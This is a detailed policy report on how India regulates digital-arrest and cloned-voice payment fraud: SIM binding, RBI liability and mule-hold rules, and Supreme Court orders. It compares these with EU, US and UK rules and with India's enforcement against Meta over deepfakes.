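People buying a SIM card in India must prove their identity, and one person can normally hold no more than nine SIMs. Under the Telecommunications Act, 2023, obtaining a SIM by fraud or impersonation is punishable by up to three years in prison. The Kozhikode fraudster got round the identity check by using a farmer's SIM.

The telecom department was supposed to have a Biometric Identity Verification System ready by December 2026, according to Telangana Today's *WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts involved in digital arrest scams since January* (2026). It would let the authorities see in real time how many SIMs someone was getting across all phone companies. In February the Supreme Court wanted the accompanying user identification rules notified within three weeks, but in August they were still at the "final stage", SCC Online reports. The Court also asked the department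 what it had done about phone companies and sales agents that had contributed to digital arrests.

Caller-name display, which phone companies began introducing in late 2025, shows the name under which the caller's SIM is registered. If the Kozhikode fraudster had made an ordinary call from the farmer's SIM, the victim would have seen a stranger's name instead of his friend's. But the display doesn't cover WhatsApp calls, and a gang that rents SIMs can choose SIMs registered under plausible names. It also reveals honest callers' names to strangers, for example when a woman rings a seller about a second-hand sofa.

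### Tying an account to a SIM

WhatsApp needs a SIM only once, to receive a code when someone opens an account. A gang can therefore buy a SIM in India, pass the code to Cambodia and keep using the account there after the phone company cancels the SIM.

On 28 November 2025 the telecom department gave WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and similar apps 90 days to introduce SIM binding, which means the apps work only while the registered SIM is in the phone. The order also requires the apps to log users out of their browser versions at least every six hours. With SIM binding, cancelling a SIM would also disable the account, and a gang abroad would need to smuggle the SIM cards out of India.

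The deadline passed in February 2026. In April the government told the Supreme Court that WhatsApp had committed to SIM binding, apparently within four to six months. The government wanted MeitY to hold the company to that commitment. It is unclear whether WhatsApp has finished. The Broadband India Forum, an industry group, questioned whether the department's powers over telecoms extend to apps.

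SIM binding would inconvenience honest users, such as travellers who swap in a local SIM and office workers who use WhatsApp in a browser. Gangs may also switch to accounts opened with foreign numbers. The order would not have stopped the Kozhikode fraudster if he kept the farmer's SIM in his phone.

### What WhatsApp found

In January 2026, after complaints from I4C, MeitY and the telecom department, WhatsApp began investigating digital arrest scams. By then, government agencies had used section 79 notices to flag about 3,800 accounts linked to scams, but only 17 of these involved digital arrests, according to Deccan Herald. WhatsApp looked for patterns such as common names, reused media and accounts that acted together. It used these patterns to map whole networks, mostly run from South-East Asia, particularly Cambodia, and banned 9,400 accounts in about 12 weeks.

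The investigation suggests that takedown notices work poorly against this fraud, because they reach one account at a time and usually after a victim has complained. It's harder to tell how much fraud the bans prevented, because the government's report to the Court, as the press described it, included no figures for victims contacted, accounts banned by mistake or gangs that came back with new numbers. WhatsApp bans millions of Indian accounts in a typical month, mostly for spam, so 9,400 is comparatively few.

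WhatsApp also said it was building software to find accounts that use police or government logos as profile pictures. It planned to hide the profile pictures of suspicious unknown callers and was considering a warning for calls from newly created accounts. These measures would work even when a scam uses no AI, because they target the use of official imagery rather than signs of AI-generated media. A warning might also reach victims before they believe the caller.

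### A kill switch for calls

On 4 August 2026, the Supreme Court asked MeitY, the telecom department and I4C to study a time-based "kill switch" for audio and video calls, but did not order anyone to build one. The three bodies were to consult the affected companies and write a brief note on whether the switch was feasible, how well it would work, what safeguards it would need and what the alternatives were.

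The idea is presumably to cut off long calls, since digital arrests can go on for days. WhatsApp could do this despite its encryption, because it knows how long a call has lasted. But a fixed limit would interrupt online classes and families who leave a video call running with a sick relative, and a scammer could just call back. A warning on long calls from unsaved numbers would cause less trouble, and a victim might notice it. By early December there was no sign that the government had adopted either measure.

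### Risky numbers and mule accounts

Since May 2025 the telecom department's Financial Fraud Risk Indicator has rated suspicious phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk. The ratings are based on fraud complaints, public reports of suspicious calls and information from banks. A payment app can refuse a transfer to a number rated very high risk and show a warning for a lower rating. In June 2025 the RBI told banks to use the ratings.

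The department said the indicator had prevented losses of about Rs 660 crore (6.6 billion rupees) in its first six months. That figure presumably includes payments that banks refused or customers abandoned, some of which may have been genuine. A gang's new number has no rating until someone complains about it.

Banks can look for mule accounts with MuleHunter.AI, a program from the RBI's innovation arm that detects suspicious patterns, such as an account that receives large sums from strangers and is emptied within minutes. About 26 of 53 banks had adopted it by February 2026, according to the Supreme Court's order, and many banks also have their own tools. The order gave no figures for how many mules MuleHunter finds or how many honest customers it flags. The Court has since asked banks how many frauds they stopped and how many they discovered only after the money had gone, which would be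 a better measure than adoption.

I4C keeps a suspect registry that banks can check. It held 3.29 million mule accounts by June 2026, according to *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026). In May the RBI's innovation arm and I4C signed a data-sharing agreement, so MuleHunter can learn from accounts that other banks have already reported. The registry can also harm innocent people, such as the slum dwellers whose identity cards the Kozhikode suspect used to open accounts.

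### What the RBI requires, and from when

The RBI has dealt with payments in several separate sets of rules, most of which are not yet in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication of payments | In force | 1 April 2026 |
| Liability for fraud, and compensation for small losses | Final since 24 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Temporary holds on suspected mule money | Final since 27 November 2026 | 1 July 2027, or earlier if a bank chooses |
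| Stop Switch and trusted-person approval | Draft | 1 July 2027, as proposed |
| Compulsory one-hour delay | Reportedly dropped | None |

The authentication rules require two proofs that the customer approved a payment, and at least one must normally be unique to that payment, such as a one-time password (OTP). If a bank breaks these rules and the customer loses money as a result, the bank must cover the whole loss. The rules protect against a thief who has stolen a password but do little for a customer who has been tricked or frightened into paying, because the customer passes every check.

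### The delay that became optional

A compulsory delay would have helped in these cases. P. S. Radhakrishnan discovered the Kozhikode fraud soon after paying, so if his transfer had been held for an hour, he could probably have cancelled it. A delay would do less for the victim of a digital arrest, who may still be on a video call with the gang when the hour ends.

In August the Supreme Court directed the RBI to implement a delay mechanism. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) cites reports that the RBI had dropped the mandatory one-hour cooling period by 23 November. Its new draft gives customers two tools instead, which Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) describes:

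- **The Stop Switch** lets customers immediately block further payments out of their accounts, except recurring payments and certain debits by the bank. It can't bring back money already sent, and a victim who believes the caller is a police officer has no reason to use it.
- **The trusted person** is someone the customer chooses, who must approve any transfer above a limit the customer sets. The approval has to come within an hour. The scheme is voluntary.

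Having a trusted person approve payments is the better idea for digital arrests, because the gang depends on keeping the victim away from family. A message asking a daughter to approve Rs 20 lakh would end many of these scams. But the people most at risk would have to sign up before a scammer called. The protection would also be much weaker if customers could switch it off or raise their limit at once, because the caller could order them to do so.

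*Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, argues that giving customers more control should not excuse banks from preventing fraud and compensating victims. The worry is reasonable, because a bank could try to blame a customer for not having turned those controls on.

### Holding money on suspicion

The holds that follow a call to 1930 depend on a victim's complaint, but under the directions of 27 November a bank can also act on its own suspicion. Gupta describes the procedure for urban co-operative banks, and the RBI issued parallel directions for five other kinds of bank.

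Suppose a student's account normally receives Rs 8,000 a month and then receives Rs 12 lakh. The bank can place a hold if it is highly suspicious and someone sufficiently senior approves. It must promptly tell the student why, how to get the hold lifted and which officer to contact. The student has seven days to explain, and the bank then has seven days to decide. If it keeps the hold, or if the student doesn't reply, it must report the case to the police. If the bank receives no valid legal direction within 30 days to continue the hold, it must lift it on the 31st day, provided its own further checks satisfy it.

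This would address one of the Kochi architects' complaints, at least where the bank acts on its own suspicion, because the customer learns of the hold and the reason for it. The RBI also shortened the deadlines from its September draft, which gave customers 20 days to explain and allowed holds of up to 60 days, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The draft covered flagged transactions of Rs 1,000 or more and treated freezing a whole account as a last resort. The final text also warns banks not to freeze whole accounts mechanically.

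Gupta's main objection is that small co-operative banks have the same duties as large ones but may lack the staff to judge fairly what is suspicious. A large bank can run a fraud desk all night, but a small one may hold too much money or follow the procedure only as a formality.

### Why victims have borne the loss

The Reserve Bank of India's *Customer Protection* circular (2017), which has governed these disputes, limits customers' liability for "unauthorised" transactions. If a thief empties an account without the customer's involvement, the bank generally has to prove that the customer was at fault. But a victim who types in the PIN has authorised the payment, and the bank has only followed its customer's instructions.

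Two court cases show why this distinction matters. In 2026 the Bombay High Court told HDFC Bank to reimburse about Rs 38 lakh to a customer whose phone number fraudsters had taken over, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). Proof that someone had entered an OTP was not enough to show that the customer was negligent. In 2025 the Rajasthan High Court upheld a refund of Rs 38.93 lakh from IDBI Bank on similar grounds. Neither customer had made the payments, and a digital arrest victim who had transferred the same amount would have had a much weaker claim.

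### The rules from January 2027

The Reserve Bank of India's new liability rules are final, although press reports about the Supreme Court case can make them sound like proposals. The RBI published a draft in March and issued directions for seven classes of bank on 24 June, according to its *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026). They apply to payments made from 1 January 2027.

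The biggest change is that the definition of a fraudulent transaction now includes a payment that the customer approved "under coercion or duress". That fits a digital arrest, but it doesn't clearly fit the Kozhikode fraud, in which nobody threatened Radhakrishnan and he paid because he thought he was helping a friend. Economic Laws Practice, a law firm, thinks the definition covers impersonation fraud and other social engineering. The wording is narrower than that, so victims of a cloned voice may have to argue that a plea for help amounts to coercion.

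A victim who fits the definition doesn't automatically get a refund. The Reserve Bank of India's directions for *Rural Co-operative Banks* (2026) divide the cases by who was at fault:

- **The bank.** The customer gets everything back. Examples of negligence include not sending payment alerts, not offering a way to report fraud at any hour, and not acting diligently on a report.
- **Someone else in the payment system**, such as a payment app or a phone company. The customer gets everything back after reporting the fraud within five days.
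- **The customer.** The customer bears the loss until reporting it, apart from a limited payment for small losses. Examples include sharing an OTP, installing a malicious app and ignoring a specific, clear warning from the bank that a payment is probably a scam.

The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, and must answer a complaint within 45 days, or 60 if the fraud crossed a border. It also bears the loss from any unauthorised payments made after the customer reports the fraud.

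The rule on warnings could decide many digital arrest cases. Callers can easily tell victims to dismiss warnings in the bank's app, and a bank that displayed a good warning could then blame a customer who was too frightened to heed it. If neither the bank nor the customer was careless, the rules don't expressly assign the loss. Economic Laws Practice reads them as requiring the bank to refund the customer unless it can prove negligence, which follows naturally from the bank having the burden of proof.

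### Up to Rs 25,000, once

Customers who were negligent can still receive a payment if they acted in good faith and lost no more than Rs 50,000 in total. The payment is 85% of the net loss or Rs 25,000, whichever is less. Each person can claim only once, and must report the fraud both to the bank and to 1930 or the portal within five days.

If Radhakrishnan's loss of Rs 40,000 had qualified, he would have received Rs 25,000. The RBI would have paid Rs 19,118 of this, and his bank and the bank that received the money would have paid Rs 2,941 each. Someone who lost Rs 50,001 would get nothing.

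This will help few victims of digital arrests. In the first eight months of 2026 they filed 21,928 complaints involving more than Rs 647 crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). The average was nearly Rs 3 lakh per complaint, about six times the limit, though a few very large losses probably raise it. The five days also run from the payment, not from when the victim realises it was fraud. The Ambala couple were under "arrest" for 13 days, so by the end it would have been too late to report anything they had paid in the first week.

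The banks' contributions seem too small to change their behaviour. A bank that lets a gang open a mule account pays at most Rs 2,941 towards a victim's compensation. The scheme covers only frauds in its first year, and the RBI said at the draft stage that it would then aim to raise the banks' share and reduce or end its own, according to Lokmat Times' *RBI issues draft review framework to safeguard fraudulent digital transactions* (2026).

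### What the Supreme Court wants added

At a hearing on 29 October 2026, the Court went much further. It said the RBI's rules must make financial institutions compensate victims of digital arrest or cyber fraud if a failure of due diligence caused the loss. The compensation should be "not less than the amount lost by the customer", according to The Hitavada's *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims if due diligence fails* (2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant thought banks would never change their behaviour without a penalty.

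The June rules already give a full refund when the customer's own bank is negligent. The Court's phrase "failure of due diligence" could go further in two ways. It could include letting a pensioner transfer their life savings in an afternoon, which the RBI's examples of negligence don't mention. The judges wanted banks to suspend payments that don't match a customer's history and, where necessary, check them in person. It could also cover the bank that opened the mule account. The June rules might treat that bank's failure as a fault elsewhere in the payment system, but they deal with such faults under unauthorised payments, and a payment made under duress may not count as one.

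Attorney General R. Venkataramani, appearing for the RBI, told the Court that the RBI could issue its framework by 30 November and put it into effect by 31 December, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Urges RBI To Make Banks Compensate Digital Arrest Fraud Victims*. The RBI issued its directions on holds by the first date, but banks don't have to follow them until July. Neither Gupta nor EconoTimes mentions a compensation clause in them. By early December there was no sign that the RBI had widened the June rules. The judges had warned that they might step in if the framework didn't make institutions liable.

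### Friction, privacy and carelessness

Every check on payments also stops some legitimate ones. Indians make more than 20 billion payments a month on UPI, the country's instant payment system. If banks stopped one in 10,000, they would interrupt about 2 million a month, some of them hospital deposits or wages. This is the best argument against delaying all transfers. It is a weaker argument against delaying large payments to people the customer has never paid before, because those payments are rarer and much more likely to be fraudulent.

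Privacy is the more serious objection to the measures on phones. SIM binding and caller-name display make it harder to use a number that doesn't lead back to a registered person. That helps the police, but it also makes anonymity harder for a journalist's source or a woman hiding from a violent husband. The problem with risk ratings and the suspect registry is that a wrong entry can spread to many banks, and the person it names may not know. The directions on holds require banks to give reasons, and the same duty would be useful for refusals based on a rating or a registry entry.

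Banks also worry that customers will take less care if someone else covers their losses. The RBI's scheme guards against this by leaving at least 15% of the loss with the customer and paying each customer only once. False claims may be a bigger risk. A customer could send Rs 29,000 to a friend, report a fraud and collect Rs 24,650. But he would have to file a false police complaint, and the friend's account could be frozen and added to I4C's registry.

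The argument that refunds make customers careless has little force for digital arrests, because the victims are frightened and nobody would accept days of threats on camera because a refund might follow. Banks can become careless too, since a bank that bears none of the loss has less reason to question a strange payment or refuse a suspicious new account. A bank can do both far more easily than a 73-year-old on a video call with a man she believes is a judge.

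## How do the European Union and the United States deal with impersonation fraud?

In the EU and the United States, as in India until now, a customer who approves a payment to a fraudster usually bears the loss. A new EU regulation will make banks refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, but it will probably not apply until late 2028. American law focuses on the caller, and its robocall rules have covered cloned voices since 2024. Britain has gone further than both by requiring banks, since October 2024, to repay most victims, including those who sent the money themselves.

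### The caller who poses as the bank

EU law already protects customers well when a thief makes the payment. A Polish woman selling something online typed her login into a fake copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), the bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, and can then try to recover the money from her. It can refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that she committed fraud and reports them to the authorities.

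She would have had no such right if the fraudster had talked her into sending the €700 herself. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation changes this for cases where a fraudster poses as the customer's bank through a channel that appears to belong to it, such as a call showing the bank's number. The bank must then refund the full amount. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) sets out the procedure. The customer has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal in writing. It can refuse if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, but it must first ask for the customer's version of events, and it bears the burden of proof.

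The refund doesn't cover calls from someone posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser, so neither a European victim of a digital arrest nor someone in P. S. Radhakrishnan's position could claim it. This makes some sense, because a bank has some control over the use of its own phone numbers but none over the voice of a customer's friend. The RBI's rules for payments from January 2027 depend on coercion instead of on whom the caller imitates, so an Indian customer threatened by a fake policeman has a better claim than one misled by a fake banker who makes no threats. In Europe, the customer misled by the fake banker will have the better claim.

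### A name check and a four-hour wait

Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before making a transfer in euros, according to The Portugal Brief. The new regulation extends the check to all credit transfers, and a bank that carries it out wrongly must refund the customer. The check would catch a fraudster who gives the name of the victim's friend with a mule's account number, but not one who asks the victim to pay a "cousin" and gives the mule's real name. Indian payment apps also show the payee's registered name before a UPI payment.

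Customers will also be able to limit how much they can send. If they raise the limit through an app or by phone, the increase takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. They can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. A similar delay would strengthen the RBI's proposed trusted-person scheme.

### Phone companies and platforms

The regulation requires phone and internet companies to take technical measures against impersonation, including faked caller numbers. Banks that receive a suspicious payment must freeze it. India already blocks many spoofed calls, and the RBI's directions on suspected mule money will apply to similar payments from July 2027.

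India has no equivalent of the EU's rule on platforms. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after being told about it is liable to a bank that has refunded the victim. For example, if a fake bank page stays on a social network after a complaint, and a customer who found the fraudster's number there gets €5,000 back from her bank, the bank can claim that money from the network. Large platforms must also check that companies advertising financial services have permission to offer them.

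Banks can claim from a platform only if they have refunded the customer, and they will rarely have to refund someone who put money into a fake trading scheme promoted by a deepfaked celebrity. For those advertisements, the permission check and the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is pursuing Meta, matter more.

None of this is in force yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months after that, or 27 months for the name check (Clifford Chance, *Impact of PSD3*, 2026). If it is published around the turn of the year, the refunds should start in late 2028 and the wider name check in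 spring 2029.

### Who pressed "send"

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect customers against unauthorised transfers, which are those that someone else started without the customer's permission. A customer normally loses at most $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she ignores her bank statement for over 60 days.

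The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not entitle a customer to a refund if she sent the money herself, even if a caller tricked her into doing so. State commercial law governs bank wires and usually leads to the same result. Zelle, an instant-payment network owned by large banks, has required its members since 2023 to refund some victims of impostors, but this is a private rule that the network can change. The federal consumer-finance regulator sued Zelle's operator and three banks over fraud on the network in December 2024 and dropped the case three months later.

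In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a package of bills on payment fraud, after a dispute over whether federal standards should replace state ones. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) describes the package as giving banks more flexibility to fight fraud, rather than requiring them to repay victims.

### A cloned voice is an artificial voice

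The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones of real people's voices, count as artificial. People who receive such calls can sue for $500 a call or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller knowingly broke the law. State attorneys general can also sue.

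Fraud was already a crime, so the ruling matters mainly because it makes a call in a cloned voice illegal if the recipient hadn't agreed to it, without requiring proof that the call deceived anyone. This helps against companies that make thousands of calls and have an address in the United States, but it does little for someone who receives a single call from a scam compound in Cambodia, because there is nobody within reach to sue.

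The best-known enforcement case involved an election rather than financial fraud. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, and chose a local political operative's number to appear on caller ID.

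The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine for spoofing the number. It could not easily have relied on its ruling about AI voices, which came after the calls. It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls (Fortune, 2024). Lingo had vouched for the false number at the highest level of the caller-verification system that American phone companies use. In August 2024, Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to check callers more carefully.

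The FCC made Kramer's fine final that September. It told him to pay within 30 days or have the Justice Department pursue the debt, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson. There is no public sign that he has paid. Lingo's $1 million is the only part of the $8 million the FCC proposed that anyone is known to have agreed to pay. The Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported that a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

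In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines, according to Birle's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon* (2026). The FCC can therefore keep imposing fines like Kramer's, but it still depends on the Justice Department to collect from people who refuse to pay. Lingo had a business to protect and settled within three months, which suggests that phone companies are the more promising target.

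### Posing as an agency or a company

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has banned impersonating government bodies and businesses, or falsely claiming to represent them, with or without AI. Its main value is that it lets the FTC ask a federal court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed the FTC's usual legal route for recovering victims' losses.

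The FTC's impersonation rule covers posing as an organisation or its representative, so it would apply to a digital arrest caller who claimed to be an FBI agent but not to someone who cloned a friend's voice. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but it does not appear to have done so. India's criminal code already covers both cases, under its sections on posing as a public servant and on cheating by personation. It punishes the offender but does not give a regulator a way to recover victims' money.

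### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI's annual report counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The trade news site PPC Land reports 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

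Cloned-voice "distress scams", in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, made up just over $5 million of this, less than 1% of the AI total. Government impersonation, with or without AI, cost Americans far more, at $797.9 million according to IC3.

In IC3's tables, "AI Related" is a label added to complaints already listed under another type of crime, and IC3 uses it only for tracking. The AI figure is therefore rough, since it depends largely on what victims noticed and reported. Victims may not realize that a voice was cloned, or may blame AI for a human impersonator.

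India does not appear to publish a count comparable to the FBI's. The government reports complaints and losses for digital arrests, but not how many of the callers used AI, and police charges don't show this either. Adding a question about AI to the 1930 complaint form would give India a figure that is better than none, though it would have the same faults as the FBI's.

### What happened when Britain made banks pay

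Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse customers tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The rule covers scams in which the caller poses as a friend, a policeman or a bank.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned a study of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses on the main domestic payment system were about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. The share of losses repaid, including losses the rule doesn't cover, rose from 54% to 65%. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. One bank told the researchers that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment"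 in its fraud controls, which included holding risky payments, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there were no unaffected banks to compare them with. The strongest evidence that the rule caused the fall in losses is that they dropped most at the banks with the worst earlier records. Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

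UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported that losses of this kind rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Both findings can be right, because Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment and UK Finance by the date the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 total includes investment scams from before the rule. That explanation is weaker for the first half of 2026, when losses rose by another 22% and cases by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). More than two-thirds of those cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice within weeks. Some of the early improvement may not have lasted.

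Impersonation losses fell 12% in 2025. The rule may have helped, but the category that combines impersonation with invoice fraud had already been shrinking for years as a share of losses, from more than half in 2020 to under a quarter, according to Payment Expert (2026).

The finding on carelessness may matter most for India, where banks fear that refunds would make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence of reckless behaviour by British customers. A quarter of consumers knew about the rule, so it could hardly have made most people careless.

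### One call, $1,000

A gang clones the voice of a woman's close friend and uses it to call her and ask for money for an operation. She sends $1,000 (roughly Rs 90,000) to a mule account in her own country. She discovers the fraud within the hour, but the gang has already emptied the account.

**In India**, she bears the loss if she paid in December 2026. If she paid on or after 1 January 2027, she could argue that the plea for help put her under duress. If a court agreed and neither she nor the bank had been negligent, the bank would probably have to refund her. If the bank proved that she had been negligent, she would get nothing, because the RBI's compensation scheme covers only losses of up to Rs 50,000.

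In the EU, she bears the loss now and will still bear it under the new regulation, unless her bank got the name check wrong.

**In the United States**, the victim bears the loss. If she could find the caller, she could sue him under the robocall law for up to $3,000.

In Britain, the two banks would repay her, possibly less £100. The answers change if the same woman sends the same sum to a different impostor:

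| The caller poses as | India, from January 2027 | EU, under the new regulation | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend in trouble | Customer, unless a plea for help counts as duress | Customer | Customer | Banks |
| Her own bank, without threats | Probably the customer | Bank | Customer, unless Zelle's rule applies | Banks |
| A policeman threatening arrest | Bank, unless it proves she was negligent | Customer | Customer, unless Zelle's rule applies | Banks |

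Suppose that instead of sending the money herself, the customer reads a one-time password to the caller, who makes the transfer. The EU bank must refund her by the next business day and can dispute negligence afterwards. The American bank must limit her loss to $50 if she reports it within two business days, and can't increase her liability for carelessness. The Indian bank can refuse a refund under the new rules, which list sharing a one-time password as customer negligence.

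## Can India enforce its rules?

The Indian government can get platforms to remove posts within hours, but no official body is known to check whether platforms label synthetic posts. No platform appears to have lost its safe harbour over deepfakes. In fraud cases, the police register an FIR for roughly one complaint in twenty, and few of those cases end in a conviction. The CBI took on some large digital arrest cases in 2026, but its known arrests have been in India, while many of the callers work abroad.

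### One ministry, several jobs

MeitY drafts the IT Rules, interprets them in advisories and decides when to confront a platform for breaking them. India has no independent regulator for online platforms like Britain's Ofcom. The minister in charge belongs to the governing party, and the videos at issue show both that party's leaders and its opponents, so even a fair intervention can look partisan. An independent regulator would reduce the suspicion of bias, but creating one would take an Act of Parliament.

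The IT Rules contain no fines. The IT Act sets a penalty of up to Rs 1 lakh (about $1,100) for breaches that have no penalty of their own, plus limited compensation for anyone harmed. Even if this penalty covers the platforms' duties, which is doubtful, it is too small to deter Meta.

The main sanction is therefore the loss of safe harbour, and MeitY has no procedure for withdrawing it. Suppose Instagram leaves the fake video of the schoolteacher up for two days after she complains. Nothing happens to Meta unless she sues or the police name the company in an FIR. Meta would then plead section 79, and a court would decide whether it had observed due diligence. If the plea failed, the teacher or the prosecutor would still have to prove that Meta itself had broken some other law. This could take years.

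Large platforms must appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be held liable if the platform fails in its due diligence. This more immediate threat may help explain why companies that have never lost safe harbour still remove so much content.

### Has any platform lost it?

ThePrint reported in 2026 that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, although some had complied late. By early December, no court appeared to have removed that protection over a deepfake.

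Twitter, now X, came closest to losing its legal protection, in a dispute unrelated to deepfakes. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost the protection because it had not appointed the staff required by the new IT Rules. Police in Uttar Pradesh had already named Twitter in an FIR over users' posts. Twitter made the appointments, and in August the government told the court that the company was complying. No court ruled on whether the protection had lapsed.

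The threat worked because anyone could see whether Twitter had filled the positions. The government can also see whether a platform has removed a link it flagged. But checking whether a platform labels synthetic videos requires uploading some and counting how many it labels. MeitY has not published such a test or announced action against a platform for missing labels.

### Meta is called in

In August 2026 the government put more pressure on Meta over deepfakes than any platform had faced before. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and the mistaken removal of Modi's video, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire*.

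Singh (2026) reports in *Centre directs Meta to curb deepfakes* that officials met Meta's representatives several times in the first week of the month. The officials asked for a detailed plan to update Meta's algorithms and moderation, faster removal of flagged content, and closer work with the "quick response teams" in government departments. They also told the company to follow India's rules on storing data in the country. Meta admitted gaps in its systems and said it was working on them. One official told the newspaper, "You cannot run your platform in India and follow the US Constitution." Others said the talks were not meant as punishment.

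By 11 August the government was saying that it had not sought an overhaul of the algorithms, according to Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026). That may have been a retreat, or officials may have wanted only specific changes all along. They now had three main requests on deepfakes:

- A person should review a suspected deepfake before Meta removes it.
- Meta should not automatically class posts from prominent verified accounts as deepfakes.
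- Once Meta has removed a deepfake, it should stop people from uploading it again.

The third request would help victims most, because a government notice covers only the links it lists. Software can recognise a near-identical copy fairly reliably, though not a new fake of the same person.

The first request is sensible but hard to reconcile with the February rules, which require large platforms to use automated tools and give them two or three hours to remove content. The second would have protected Modi's video and Rahul Gandhi's reel, but not a student's genuine video that the software flags. Verified accounts also post deepfakes, as the parties' official accounts did during the 2026 state elections.

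A week later the government again warned Meta that it would lose safe harbour if it broke Indian law, according to Patrika's *Meta को सरकार की दो टूक* (2026). The October advisory on Meta's recommendations followed. There is no public sign that Meta delivered the plan or that MeitY took formal action against the company.

When testers posted AI content without declaring it, Instagram labelled far more of it in September than in March. But the testers were not in India, and Instagram had other reasons to improve, including the European rules that took effect in August.

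### Is Meta still an intermediary?

The government also raised a bigger threat that did not depend on any particular deepfake. Its sources argued that a company that decides "what is shown to whom" and promotes posts for payment may not be an intermediary, according to IANS's *Govt asks Meta to curb deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content* (2026). On this view, Meta resembles a publisher, which is responsible for what it prints. Singh (2026), in *Govt vs Meta*, expects other platforms that rank and promote posts to face the same question.

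Section 79 gives the argument some support, because one of its conditions for safe harbour is that the service does not select who receives a transmission. In a 2023 trademark case, the Delhi High Court held that Google was an active participant in its advertising business and could not rely on safe harbour if its sale of keywords infringed a trademark. That reasoning could apply to a fake investment advertisement that Meta was paid to show.

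It is harder to extend to ordinary posts. In a 2016 copyright case against MySpace, the same court held that the site did not lose its protection by automatically processing users' files, including by inserting advertisements. The IT Rules also require large social media intermediaries to mark posts they are paid to promote, which would make little sense if promoting posts stopped them from being intermediaries.

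The government's sources also seem to confuse whether a company is an intermediary with whether it has safe harbour. A company can be an intermediary and still lose safe harbour. If Meta were not an intermediary, the IT Rules would no longer apply to it, and the country's largest social platforms would no longer be bound by the labelling duty or the removal deadlines. Amending section 79, which the government was considering in November, would avoid this problem.

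### Banks and their regulator

The RBI has stronger enforcement powers than MeitY. It can inspect banks, order them to change their procedures and fine them. In the year to March 2025 it imposed 353 penalties totalling about Rs 55 crore on the institutions it regulates, for breaches of every kind. The average penalty was about Rs 15 lakh (roughly $17,000), a negligible sum for a large bank.

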